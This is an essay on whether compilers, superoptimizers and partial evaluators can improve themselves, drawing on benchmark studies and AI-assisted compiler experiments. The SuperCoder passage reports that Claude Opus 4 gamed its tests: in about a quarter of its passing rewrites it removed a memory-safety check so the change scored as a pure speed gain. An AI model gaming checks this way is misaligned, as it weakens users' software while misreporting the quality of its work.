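Scott tested the factor of four on a workstation of the period. He ran standard benchmark programs with the compiler's optimizations switched off and compared their speed with the manufacturer's best published results. Optimization made the integer benchmarks 3.3 times as fast on average, and the scientific ones 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years from 1955 to 2000, a factor of 3.3 is a little under 3 per cent a year, or one doubling every 26 years.

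This is not a very good test. Lopes and Regehr (2018) point out in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* that "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Scott's compiler still tidied up its output with optimization off, so his ratio probably misses part of the progress since 1955. A single ratio also can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Lopes and Regehr nevertheless think Proebsting's 4 per cent a year is probably too high.

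A better test runs old and new compilers on the same programs and the same machine. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, compares LLVM releases from 2010 and 2020 this way. Code compiled with the newer release mostly ran 10 to 20 per cent faster, a pace at which speed doubles about every 50 years. But the test used a graphics library that its programmers had already tuned by hand, which left less for the compiler to improve.

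The forum study covers more ordinary programs, comparing seven versions of Clang, from 8 to 20, on eight standard benchmarks. At the usual optimization level, version 20 produced code that was about 11 per cent faster on average than version 8's, after roughly six years of work. The gain ranged from nothing for a chess program to 47 per cent for a video encoder. For two of the eight programs, a version older than 20 gave the best result.

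Progress may have been faster since then. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared LLVM 20 with LLVM 22 in May 2026, using a new benchmark set on three machines. Scores on the integer programs rose 3.9 to 6.5 per cent in about a year, which equals or beats Proebsting's rate. However, most of the gain came from two programs. One, which works on encrypted data, ran 63 to 129 per cent faster depending on the machine, while most of the others barely changed.

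This record has another explanation besides low returns. Lopes and Regehr note that compiler teams also have to fix bugs and support new languages and processors, so only part of their effort goes into faster code. Still, decades of skilled work have sped up compiled code by a few per cent a year at best.

Compilers have also become slower. In the 2022 blog post, the newer LLVM took more than twice as long to compile with optimization on. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) found that GCC's compile times rose by about 42 per cent over nine years. Each new version can compile itself with a better optimizer, but this saves less time than the new optimizations add.

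These figures suggest how much a compiler could gain by using its extra speed to optimize itself further. The proof that self-compilation stops after one round assumes that a compiler's output doesn't depend on how fast it runs. That assumption fails for a compiler that searches for optimizations until a timer runs out, because a faster version would search further in the same time. If doubling the search time always made the resulting code 15 per cent faster, a compiler that had sped itself up by 15 per cent could use the extra speed to gain another 2.9 per cent, then 0.6, then 0.1, and would end up about 19 per cent faster than it began.

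The gain ratio in this example is about a fifth, far below the compounding threshold. The ratio for real compilers is probably lower, since LLVM's extra compile time went to ten years of new ideas, and giving the old ideas more time would presumably have achieved less. Compiler makers also avoid such timers because users want the same input to always give the same output.

### The full employment theorem

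A result known as the full employment theorem for compiler writers shows that compilers will never be perfect, and slow progress does not mean that they are close.

A perfect compiler would always emit the shortest program that behaves the same as its input. If the input runs forever without producing any output, the shortest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps to itself. Anyone could therefore find out whether a program that produces no output ever stops by compiling it and checking whether the result is that instruction. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case, so a perfect compiler is impossible.

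It also follows that every correct compiler can be improved. Any such compiler must fail to recognize at least one program that runs forever without output, because otherwise it would solve the halting problem. Adding a rule that replaces exactly that program with the one-instruction loop produces a compiler that does better on that program and no worse on any other. The new compiler must still miss some other program of this kind, so it can be improved in the same way.

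The theorem guarantees an endless supply of improvements, but it is less encouraging than it is sometimes taken to be, because the improvements in the proof are nearly worthless. Each one shortens a single useless program and adds an extra check to every compilation.

In practice, time limits compilers long before Turing's result does. Even choosing the best machine instructions for a piece of code can be an intractable search problem, and a compiler faces many such problems with, as Lopes and Regehr put it, "very little time in which to solve them". Exhaustive search can do better on very short pieces of code, but compilers otherwise rely on rules of thumb.

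### Learned rules and rules written by AI

A compiler's rules of thumb don't have to come from people. One of the most important rules governs inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and often makes further optimizations possible, but too many copies make a program large and slow. Finding the best set of calls to inline is intractable, so LLVM's programmers spent years tuning a rule for it.

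In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues at Google (2021) replaced that rule with a small neural network trained by trial and error on more than 28,000 pieces of a search application. Their best network made the application's code 5.94 per cent smaller than the hand-written rule did, and made other software up to 7 per cent smaller. The network decides only whether to inline a call. Ordinary code still does the copying, so a bad decision can waste space but can't change what the program does.

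Trofin and colleagues also used the networks to compile Clang, which made Clang smaller. But a smaller Clang does not make the networks any better at deciding what to inline. They are trained separately, before anyone uses the compiler, and stay fixed after that.

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the rule instead. Google's Gemini proposes new C++ code for the inlining decision, a separate program tunes the numbers in it, and the system rebuilds the compiler and measures the result. The best versions become starting points for further proposals. In a day and a half, the search went from a rule that never inlined anything to one that made code 5.23 per cent smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The new rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in the hand-written version. Across more than ten other programs, it did slightly better than an MLGO-style neural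 network, with an average reduction of 8.79 per cent against 8.52.

Speed was much harder to improve. Chen and colleagues used Clang itself as the test program, again starting from a rule that inlined nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro plateaued at 2.4 per cent slower than the human rule, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat it after about a week. But when Gemini 3 Pro started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempt, it finished 0.61 per cent ahead of the human rule. Each setup was run only once, but the results suggest that a good starting point can matter as much as a better model.

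A Clang that is 0.61 per cent faster would save at most about an hour in a week-long search of this kind, and it would not improve the language model that writes the rules. Some feedback could come through XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning programs, because models like Gemini are such programs. Chen and colleagues report an early result for XLA, a 7 per cent lower estimated cost on one step of the compiler's work, but that figure does not measure how fast a model runs.

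AI systems can now write whole compilers too. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without internet access. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation", the programmer Simon Willison reported.

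Carlini spent most of his effort on the evaluator. He collected test suites, wrote stricter checks when new features began to break old ones, and used GCC as a reference. When the agents all got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

The resulting compiler worked but optimized poorly. Even with all its optimizations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC with all optimizations off. It is written in Rust and compiles C, so it can't compile itself. If someone rewrote it in C, self-compilation would make it slower. GCC could build a fairly fast stage 1, but stage 1 would compile the same source into a slower stage 2. Self-compilation causes a one-time slowdown, rather than a gain, when a compiler optimizes worse than the one that built it.

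Nine months later a newer model did much better at optimization. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes work on CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the input program allows. One expert directing AI agents translated the compiler's core from the proof language Rocq into another, Lean, in about six weeks. The team then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time on each version and told it to make compiled programs faster while keeping the proof intact.

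Working in Lean, Astra cut the running time of 29 small programs by 11.7 per cent compared with the original CompCert. It designed three new optimizations and proved them correct without human help. GCC's code takes about 20 per cent less time than CompCert's on the same programs, so Astra closed more than half the gap in a day. But it was adding techniques that other compilers already had, and it tuned its changes on the same programs used to measure them.

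In Rocq, the same model with the same time budget achieved only 2.3 per cent. It got 40 candidate compilers through a full build and proof, compared with 106 in Lean. Wang and colleagues ran only one campaign in each language, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, the tools for checking changes seem to have mattered about as much as the model's ability to come up with them.

### Tyler's reply to Yudkowsky

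Yudkowsky also said that self-optimizing compilers lack insight into what they are doing. Tim Tyler, a programmer who often argued with him online in 2008, objected to treating insight as something a machine either has or lacks. He pointed to automated refactoring, in which a tool restructures a program without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function everywhere it appears or merging two copies of the same code. Tyler, who had worked on such tools, said their grasp of how to modify code had grown over decades in thousands or even millions of tiny steps, with no sign of a sudden jump.

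The obvious answer, which Tyler also received at the time, is that people wrote the code for all those steps. Tools that wrote the next step themselves, faster than people, might improve very differently. The gradual progress people made doesn't rule that out.

The 2026 experiments support Tyler's view that the ability arrives gradually. Carlini wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to "cross a threshold" and produce a compiler that could pass large test suites. But earlier Opus 4 models could just manage to produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 still failed on large real projects, which Opus 4.6 could handle. In the Lean experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1, which cut running time on the small programs by 5.0 and 2.3 per cent respectively. Unlike Astra, neither added a new optimization with its own proof, but both found better settings for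 the existing ones.

The answer to Tyler is somewhat weaker now that machines write some of the steps. But these machines are improving other programs rather than themselves. Astra's improvements to CompCert don't make Astra better at finding the next optimization.

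## The cost of search: superoptimizers

A superoptimizer searches for the best instruction sequence that computes a given function instead of applying fixed improvement rules. Unlike an ordinary compiler, it can use a gain in speed to search for the next gain, as can the compiler that searches until a timer runs out. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how steeply search time rises with program length.

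### Massalin's exhaustive search

Massalin coined the term "superoptimizer" in *Superoptimizer* (1987), although Fraser had built a program on the same idea by 1979. The user supplies a short machine-language program and a table of allowed instructions. The superoptimizer generates every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on. It runs each on a few inputs and compares the results with those of the original. Because it searches in order of length, the first program that matches is the shortest one the table allows.

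Massalin's example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time turned it into nine instructions. Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to the right case, which takes eight instructions, or six if done cleverly. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps.

It relies on the carry, a bit that the processor sets when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow. The number *x* starts in register d0, and register d1 can start with any value.

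| Instruction | What it does | *x* = −5 | *x* = 0 | *x* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add d0, d0 | Doubles d0, which pushes its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| subx d1, d1 | Sets d1 to d1 − d1 − carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| negx d0 | Negates d0, which sets the carry unless *x* was zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| addx d1, d1 | Sets d1 to d1 + d1 + carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

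Testing candidates on a few inputs made the method practical. Massalin's first version worked out a logical formula for every candidate and compared it with the original's formula. It checked 40 programs a second, enough to search programs of up to three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on test inputs instead. For the sign function, it started with −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input unchanged. It then tried every number from −1024 to 1024. Most wrong programs fail on the first or second input, so this version tested 50,000 programs a second. Massalin checked the few survivors by hand and had not yet found a wrong one.

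The new version could find 12-instruction programs in several hours, partly because it was faster. But in five hours it could test 900 million programs, enough to cover every 12-instruction program only if each position had fewer than six options. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) points out that Massalin had to restrict the search to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. The superoptimizer also skipped wasteful combinations, such as copying X to Y and then Y back to X.

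The GNU superoptimizer, which Torbjörn Granlund and Tom Wood developed in the early 1990s, gives a better idea of the usual limits. According to its documentation, the practical limit is about five instructions on most processors, and four on one with an especially rich instruction set. The longest sequence it ever produced had seven instructions and took several weeks to find.

### What a faster search buys

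If each position in a program can hold any of *m* instructions, there are *m*^*n* programs of length *n*. A superoptimizer that tests *R* programs a second for *t* seconds can therefore search up to length *n* = ln(*Rt*)/ln *m*. Making it *s* times faster adds ln *s*/ln *m* to that length.

If *m* = 50, for example, doubling the speed extends the search by 0.18 of an instruction, and a thousandfold speed-up extends it by 1.8. Programs have whole numbers of instructions, and each additional instruction requires a search 50 times as fast, so most doublings wouldn't be enough to complete another length.

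Now suppose the superoptimizer works on its own code, and each extra instruction of reach lets it make itself *f* times faster. An initial speed-up of *s* extends its reach by ln *s*/ln *m* instructions, which multiplies its speed by a further *f*^(ln *s*/ln *m*) = *s*^(ln *f*/ln *m*). On a logarithmic scale, each gain is therefore the previous gain multiplied by the gain ratio, *k* = ln *f*/ln *m*.

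If *f* is 2, then *k* is 0.18, and an initial doubling of speed grows to a factor of 2.3 before the gains run out. The loop compounds only if *f* is at least *m*, so each added instruction of reach would have to make the superoptimizer at least 50 times faster. Even *f* = 2 is very generous, because it means that a program's running time halves when the search goes from five instructions to six, and halves again at seven.

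### Storing the results

On a real processor the search grows much faster than this. Bansal and Aiken, in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), counted the possible instruction sequences for the x86 processors used in most PCs, after limiting the registers and constants a sequence could use. There were 5,453 single instructions, 29 million pairs and 162.1 billion sequences of three. Each added instruction multiplies the work by about 5,500, so doubling the search speed extends the length that can be searched in the same time by only 0.08 of an instruction.

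Bansal and Aiken shrank the search by counting sequences that differ only in register names as one and dropping any instruction that a more efficient one could replace. This left 3.11 billion sequences of three instructions. At their rate of about 500,000 sequences a second, checking these takes under two hours instead of nearly four days. But adding a fourth instruction would multiply the work by roughly 2,600, to about half a year on a single machine.

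Their system also had a small feedback loop, based on an idea of Massalin's. Every part of a shortest program must itself be as short as possible, or replacing that part would shorten the whole. The system could therefore use a table of the best two-instruction sequences to decide which three-instruction sequences to skip. When the goal was smaller code, this raised the total reduction in the search at length three from 52 times to 60. The superoptimizer's earlier results made its next search about 15 per cent faster, enough to extend the length it could search in the same time by only a fiftieth of an instruction.

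Storing results for later use helped much more. Massalin's program started a new search for every function, whereas Bansal and Aiken collected short sequences from existing software, searched for replacements for all of them at once, and saved what they found as rules. To optimize a new program, their optimizer only had to look up its sequences, which took less than two seconds for the test programs. Rules learned from a standard set of benchmark programs also captured 97 per cent of the optimizations available in the Firefox browser.

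On six small array-processing routines, the resulting code ran 1.7 to 10 times as fast as GCC's, partly because it used instructions that handle several numbers at once, which GCC made little or no use of. Whole programs ran only 1 to 5 per cent faster. One of them, GCC itself, lost 2.44 per cent of its instructions. Even if each instruction added to the search's reach made programs 5 per cent faster, *k* in the illustration above would be about 0.01.

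Denali, a superoptimizer that Joshi, Nelson and Randall described in 2002, avoids most of the search by considering only correct programs. Its designers gave it a list of equalities, such as that doubling a number is the same as adding it to itself. Denali uses these to build a set of programs equivalent to the original, then picks the fastest. This lets it handle longer programs and more kinds of instruction. However, as Schkufza and colleagues note, its results can be no better than the rules that experts write for it.

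### Credit for being nearly right

An exhaustive search treats a program that is wrong in one bit the same as one that is wrong in every bit. Schkufza and colleagues built a superoptimizer, STOKE, that uses this difference to guide its search. It starts with a sequence of instructions and makes random changes, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one. It scores each version by combining the number of wrong bits in its output, over 32 test inputs, with an estimate of its running time. STOKE always keeps a change that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, to avoid getting stuck. Unlike exhaustive search, this method isn't guaranteed to find the best program.

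A search can need far fewer tries when partly correct programs score better than random ones. Suppose the right program has 11 instructions, with 50 options for each. If only the complete program scores better than a random one, the search may need 50^11 tries, or about five billion billion. If every correct instruction improves the score, the search needs at most 11 × 50 = 550 tries. In that ideal case, doubling the search speed doubles the length of program it can find in a given time, whereas in the first case it adds only 0.18 of an instruction. Real programs fall between these extremes.

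STOKE's best-known result is for a multiplication routine in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Starting from 116 lines of unoptimized code, it found an 11-instruction version that was 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten one. GCC's code splits a large multiplication into four smaller ones, while STOKE's does it with a single instruction. No series of small, correct edits leads from one to the other. Schkufza and colleagues therefore added a separate phase that starts from random instructions and ignores speed until it has a correct program.

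STOKE's performance depended heavily on its scoring rule. At first, it gave credit for a correct value only if the value was in the correct register. With this rule, STOKE did little better than random guessing in the time the final version took to solve the multiplication problem. Schkufza and colleagues then changed the rule to give nearly full credit for the right value in the wrong place.

For some functions, a nearly correct output doesn't help the search find a correct program. One test was to round a number up to the next power of two, which in binary is a single 1 followed by zeros. A program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong, but it contains nothing that leads to the right answer. STOKE's first phase failed on three of the 25 bit-manipulation problems, although its second phase could still improve the original code.

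Later work automated part of the design of the search. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) used machine learning to adjust STOKE's search to reach the lowest expected cost within a fixed number of tries. This is type II learning in Good's sense, since the search gets better at improving programs. But the system did not change the learning procedure, which people had written.

AlphaDev, from Google DeepMind, uses its earlier attempts to learn where to search. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned programming into a game in which each move adds one instruction and the player wins by building a correct, fast program. A neural network predicts which moves are promising. The network trains on the games it plays, so a better network produces better games, which improve the network further.

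AlphaDev found new routines that sort three numbers in 17 instructions and five numbers in 42, where the best human versions took 18 and 46. For four numbers, it only matched the human version, at 28. One saving came in a step that takes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough.

The gains shrank as the problems grew. A variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions when sorting six numbers, two for seven and one for eight. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that the new routines made LLVM's sorting library up to 70 per cent faster on short lists, but only about 1.7 per cent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. Timings for 16 numbers in a news item, *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms*, amount to a saving of about 10 per cent. A long sort calls the short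 routines many times, but it spends most of its time on other work, which AlphaDev left unchanged.

In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack solved the same problem without a neural network. They returned to enumeration, with new rules for which partial programs to extend first and which to abandon. Their search was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev's, and it ran on an ordinary laptop instead of a cluster of AI chips. It could even list every correct routine for sorting three numbers.

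### When two programs are the same

A superoptimizer must also establish that its new program does the same thing as the old one on every input. No procedure can do this for all programs, because such a procedure, like a perfect compiler, would solve the halting problem. It could determine whether a program P ever stops by comparing a program that runs P, discards its output and then prints 0 with one that only prints 0.

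The proof doesn't rule out checking equivalence for particular kinds of program. A sequence of instructions without loops always stops, and if it works only on registers, it has a finite number of possible inputs. Two 64-bit inputs have about 3 × 10^38 combinations, far too many to try, but a solver can treat each bit as a logical variable and look for an input on which two programs differ. If it proves there is none, the programs are equivalent.

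Bansal and Aiken ran such a solver on the candidates that passed their tests and, unlike Massalin, found a number of wrong programs. A wrong program can pass if, for example, it checks whether two computed values are equal. Random inputs almost never make them equal, so the tests rarely cover that case.

Proofs are also slow. On their benchmarks, Schkufza and colleagues could carry out fewer than 100 proofs a second, compared with almost 500,000 tests, so STOKE attempts a proof only after a program has passed every test. Loops are much harder. In a feasibility study for commercial use, the software company Embecosm calls them extremely difficult to superoptimize, mainly because it is hard to verify that two loops are equivalent. Researchers have built tools that can handle some loops, but no tool can handle all of them.

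*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes a superoptimizer that uses a solver to construct programs as well as check them. Given a set of instructions, the solver looks for a way to connect them that produces the right answer on some input. It then checks whether the result is right on all inputs. If not, Souper rules out that arrangement and tries again. In the worst case this is no better than trying every arrangement, but it usually does much better.

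Souper also came close to self-application. It runs inside LLVM, and Sasnauskas and colleagues used it to compile LLVM and Clang. To be safe, they let it make only one kind of change, replacing a computation with a constant when the answer is always the same. The resulting Clang was 4.4 per cent smaller but about 2 per cent slower, and they could not explain the slowdown. The first build took 88 minutes instead of 13, although stored results cut later builds to 14. Even a faster Clang would have done little to speed up the next round of optimization, since Souper is slow mainly because it has to wait for the solver.

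Proofs did not prevent errors either. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used a more powerful analysis, 92 of about 17,000 tests of the new compiler failed. They suspected that LLVM's own code was at fault for relying on operations whose results the language leaves undefined. Souper is free to change what such code does. In another case, the solver gave a wrong answer.

Errors matter more in a program that rewrites itself, because a faulty optimizer can damage everything it later produces. Souper made about 85,000 replacements when it compiled LLVM. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, each round would have an 8 per cent chance of introducing at least one error.

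Souper was more useful as a source of suggestions. Microsoft's engineers picked 40 of its discoveries, rewrote each in a more general form and added them to the Visual C++ compiler by hand. This made a build of Windows 10 about 0.02 per cent smaller. LLVM's developers also adopted some. But Sasnauskas and colleagues observe that every suggestion added to the compiler leaves Souper with less to find.

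### Language models as superoptimizers

Language models can work on much longer programs because they don't enumerate possibilities. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on programs that averaged 130 lines of machine instructions and included loops. The programs in earlier superoptimizer benchmarks had at most 15 lines and no loops. Each model received a C program along with GCC's best version of it and tried to write a faster one. Claude Opus 4 did best, with an average speed-up of 1.43 times. Only 51.5 per cent of its programs passed all the tests, and the average counts the failures as no speed-up.

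Wei and colleagues then trained a small model by rewarding it for speed whenever its program passed every test. The share of its programs that passed rose from 61.4 to 95.0 per cent, and its average speed-up rose from 1.10 to 1.46 times. The best of eight attempts before training was about as good as a single attempt afterwards. Training had built the results of a wider search into the model, much as Bansal and Aiken's database stored them as rules. With the best of eight attempts, the trained model's speed-up rose further, to 1.93 times.

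A loop that alternates between search and training could perhaps go further than one that only speeds up the search. Wei and colleagues made one pass through their training programs, so their results don't show how quickly the gains would shrink. The trained model also depended on GCC. When it received the C program without GCC's version, it produced no working code.

Passing tests is a weaker standard than proof, and the models exploited the difference. In one valid rewrite, Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number with a single equivalent instruction. But in roughly a quarter of its successful rewrites, it removed a safety check that detects when a program has overwritten part of its own memory. The output on ordinary inputs is the same without the check, so the program still passes the tests and the removal is scored as a pure gain.

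Turning a discovery into a general compiler rule is harder than speeding up one program. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents real reports of optimizations that LLVM had missed. In one case, LLVM had missed that shifting 4 right by *x* places and keeping the last bit gives 1 only when *x* is 2. LLVM's developers wrote a rule that covers every power of two and some other constants. An agent using OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models wrote a narrower rule that left out those other constants and one of the two kinds of shift.

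None of the agents matched the human developers on both correctness and usefulness. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote rules that were correct about as often as the developers' rules but improved far fewer programs. The rules from agents using Gemini 3 Flash improved about as many programs as the developers' but contained more errors. Stronger models have since appeared, and in the CompCert experiment GPT-6 Astra both designed new optimizations and proved them correct.

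### Where the extra reach came from

Faster hardware contributed little to this progress. Massalin's computer ran at 16 megahertz in 1987, and Bansal and Aiken's ran at 3 gigahertz in 2006. With 50 instructions to choose from, that nearly 190-fold increase would have let an exhaustive search cover programs only 1.3 instructions longer. The larger advances came from changes people made to the method, such as running quick tests before attempting a proof, saving results as rules and giving credit for partly correct programs. Training a neural network moved some of the work to the machine, but people still chose what to reward and how to train.

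An older superoptimizer could hardly have made such changes to itself. Some of them, such as skipping sequences that differ only in their register names, leave the final answer the same, as a superoptimizer requires, but they take far more than a dozen instructions to write, which is too long for it to search. Others, such as STOKE's random search, often return a different program from the one an exhaustive search would find, so a superoptimizer examining its own code would reject them as errors.

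## Self-application: partial evaluators and supercompilers

A partial evaluator specializes another program to inputs known in advance. It can use its own code to produce a new program that makes compilers, whereas a self-hosting compiler that compiles its own code only produces another copy of itself. Partial evaluators are therefore a good place to test whether access to its own code lets a system keep improving.

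The function power(*x*, *n*) computes *x* to the power *n* by returning 1 if *n* is zero and *x* × power(*x*, *n* − 1) otherwise. If a program only uses it to compute cubes, a partial evaluator can do part of the computation with *n* = 3 before *x* is known. Since 3 is not zero, it replaces power(*x*, 3) with *x* × power(*x*, 2), and continues until *n* reaches zero. This leaves *x* × *x* × *x* × 1, which it simplifies to *x* × *x* × *x*. The specialized function avoids the original's four tests, three subtractions and three recursive calls.

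Given *x* = 5 but no value for *n*, the partial evaluator can do very little. It can't determine whether *n* is zero, so if it keeps replacing calls, it produces 5 × power(5, *n* − 1), then 5 × 5 × power(5, *n* − 2), and so on forever. A partial evaluator therefore has to decide which calls to replace.

Researchers often call a partial evaluator *mix*. If *r* = mix(*p*, *a*), then running *r* on the remaining input *b* must give the same answer as running *p* on *a* and *b* together. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in the 1930s that storing *a* inside a copy of *p* always meets this requirement, but doing so doesn't make the program faster. The hard part is producing an *r* that does less work than *p*.

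### The three Futamura projections

An interpreter runs a program by reading its instructions one at a time and carrying them out. Suppose a program in a simple calculator language consists of the instructions "double" and "add one". For every number *x* the user enters, the interpreter reads "double", looks up what it means, doubles *x*, and then handles "add one" the same way. When mix specializes the interpreter to this program, it does the reading and looking up in advance and leaves only 2*x* + 1, so in effect it has compiled the program.

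The computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura pointed this out in 1971. He also noticed that someone who compiles many programs this way gives mix the same interpreter every time. Because the interpreter is known in advance, mix can be specialized to it. By 1973 he had added a third step, specializing mix to itself.

| Formula | What mix specializes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mix(interpreter, program) | An interpreter to one program | A compiled version of that program |
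| mix(mix, interpreter) | Mix to one interpreter | A compiler for the interpreter's language |
| mix(mix, mix) | Mix to itself | A compiler generator, which turns interpreters into compilers |

*Programs as Diagrams* (2022) suggests that if each of these steps gave a tenfold speed-up, all three together would give a thousandfold speed-up. But the speed-ups apply to different jobs, so they don't compound. Suppose a program takes 1,000 seconds to run in an interpreter and 100 seconds once compiled. If mix takes 10 seconds to compile it, the total falls to 110 seconds. With a ready-made compiler that takes one second, the total is 101 seconds. The compiler generator doesn't reduce the total further, because it only saves time for someone who wants a compiler for another language.

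Self-application makes compiling faster but doesn't improve the compiled code. By the definition of mix, running mix(mix, interpreter) on a program gives mix(interpreter, program), which is the same compiled program that the unspecialized mix produces.

Even the speedup from compiling has a limit. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) includes a theorem that partial evaluation can remove all the overhead of interpretation. If interpreting a program makes it 50 times slower, specialization can make it 50 times faster than the interpreted version, but there is then no interpretive overhead left to remove.

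### Getting Mix to work on itself

For more than ten years these were only equations. In November 1983, Harald Søndergaard, a teaching assistant at the University of Copenhagen, got talking with Neil Jones, who taught programming languages there. As Sestoft and Søndergaard (2024) recount in *The Genesis of Mix*, nobody had yet built a partial evaluator that did anything substantial with its own code. Jones thought they could have one working by mid-January, in time for a conference, but it took until October 1984.

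Early versions of their program, Mix, determined during each run whether to replace each function call or leave it in the output. When the team ran Mix on its own code, it either simplified almost nothing, produced an enormous program or never finished. Peter Sestoft, an undergraduate on the project, once started a run, went to lunch, and came back to find the computer operator angry because the output had filled the last 20 megabytes of the department's disk. The team began calling its designs TOUPE, for "Tomorrow's Outdated Useless Partial Evaluator".

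The solution was to make these decisions beforehand, in a separate step that labelled each part of a program "static" if it depended only on inputs available during specialization, or "dynamic" if it depended on later ones. Mix then followed the labels.

Labels matter most when Mix specializes itself. If Mix specializes itself to an interpreter without labels specifying which of the interpreter's two inputs comes first, the result must handle the program arriving before the data, the data arriving before the program, and other combinations. It would be huge and hardly recognizable as a compiler. If the labels specify that the program comes first, Mix can discard the code for the other cases, leaving an ordinary compiler.

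*An experiment in partial evaluation* (Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard, 1985) reported that Mix had generated working compilers and a compiler generator, all of a reasonable size. *Extended abstract of MIX* (1988), by the same three researchers, described the compilers as being for "toy languages". People had to label the function calls by hand until the team found an automatic method in 1985 or 1986.

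Mix had access to all of its own source code from the start, so lack of access can't explain the months of failure. Self-application turned out to require information about which parts of a computation could be done early, which the source code did not mark. A sufficient self-description may therefore have to include more than the complete code.

The labels also limited Mix, because deciding everything beforehand generally leads to less thorough specialization of ordinary programs than deciding along the way. Mix became able to improve itself by giving up some of its power to improve other programs, which suggests that the two abilities don't always rise together.

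### A generator that reproduces itself

Further self-application adds nothing. Write *cogen* for the compiler generator, mix(mix, mix). For any program *p*, cogen(*p*) gives mix(mix, *p*). Putting mix in place of *p* gives

cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen.

The generator reproduces itself exactly, like stages 2 and 3 of a GCC build.

Applying a compiler generator to a specializer is sometimes called the fourth Futamura projection. It yields something new if the specializer differs from the one used to make the generator. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016) gives the example of a compiler generator for C programs. If someone writes a specializer for Python programs in C, the generator can turn it into a compiler generator for Python. But the new ability comes from the person who wrote the Python specializer.

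The choice of starting compiler generator doesn't affect the final product either. In *Bootstrapping compiler generators from partial evaluators*, Glueck applies an existing compiler generator to a new specializer *s*, applies the resulting program to *s*, and then applies the result of that to *s* again. By the definitions, the final product is *s* specialized to itself. In his test, these three steps recreated a compiler generator that two other researchers had made by self-application two decades earlier, and were faster than self-application.

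The first of the three projections, specializing an interpreter to a program, is used in practice, for example in Graal, a Java compiler. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* also lists partial evaluators that can carry out all three, but describes them as impractical for reasons such as performance.

### Supercompilation

A supercompiler runs another program symbolically and builds a more efficient one from the trace. Valentin Turchin began working on the idea in Moscow in the early 1970s. (He is not the Turchin who wrote *Levels of Self-Improvement*.) Partial evaluation mostly exploits known inputs, whereas a supercompiler can often improve a program even when no inputs are known.

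Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and then adds one to each result. It goes through two lists, the original and the doubled one. The supercompiler starts by running the program on an unknown list, a process called *driving*. If the list is empty, so is the answer. Otherwise the list has a first number, *x*, and a remainder. The answer starts with 2*x* + 1, and the program still has to double each number in the remainder and add one to it.

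That is the original task with a shorter list, so the supercompiler replaces it with a jump back to the start, a step called *folding*. The new program outputs 2*x* + 1 for each number in a single pass and never builds the doubled list.

Folding fails if the task never repeats exactly. For example, when a program reverses a list by moving numbers one at a time onto a second list, the second list grows at every step, so driving would continue forever. The supercompiler therefore *generalizes*, replacing the growing list with a variable that stands for any list. Every step then has the same form and folding works, but the supercompiler can no longer use the fact that the second list started out empty. Generalizing too early loses information that could have helped simplify the program, while generalizing too late makes the output huge.

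In *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986), Valentin Turchin compared this to the way people do science: they observe a process, generalize, and build a model that no longer needs the original. His supercompiler received a program that checks whether a binary number *x* satisfies 11011110 + *x* = 100010100 (222 + *x* = 276 in decimal) and returned one that checks whether *x* is 110110 (54). It had solved the equation using only the rules for adding and comparing numbers. Turchin, who described supercompilation as "creation of algorithms," also reported deriving the usual method of binary subtraction from the definition of addition and a general procedure for solving equations.

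He hoped for much more, and described a question-answering system with a slow, flexible short-term memory for new facts and a fast long-term memory. When it had no questions to answer, it would "sleep" and supercompile the new facts into the long-term memory. He called this a step towards a "computer individual".

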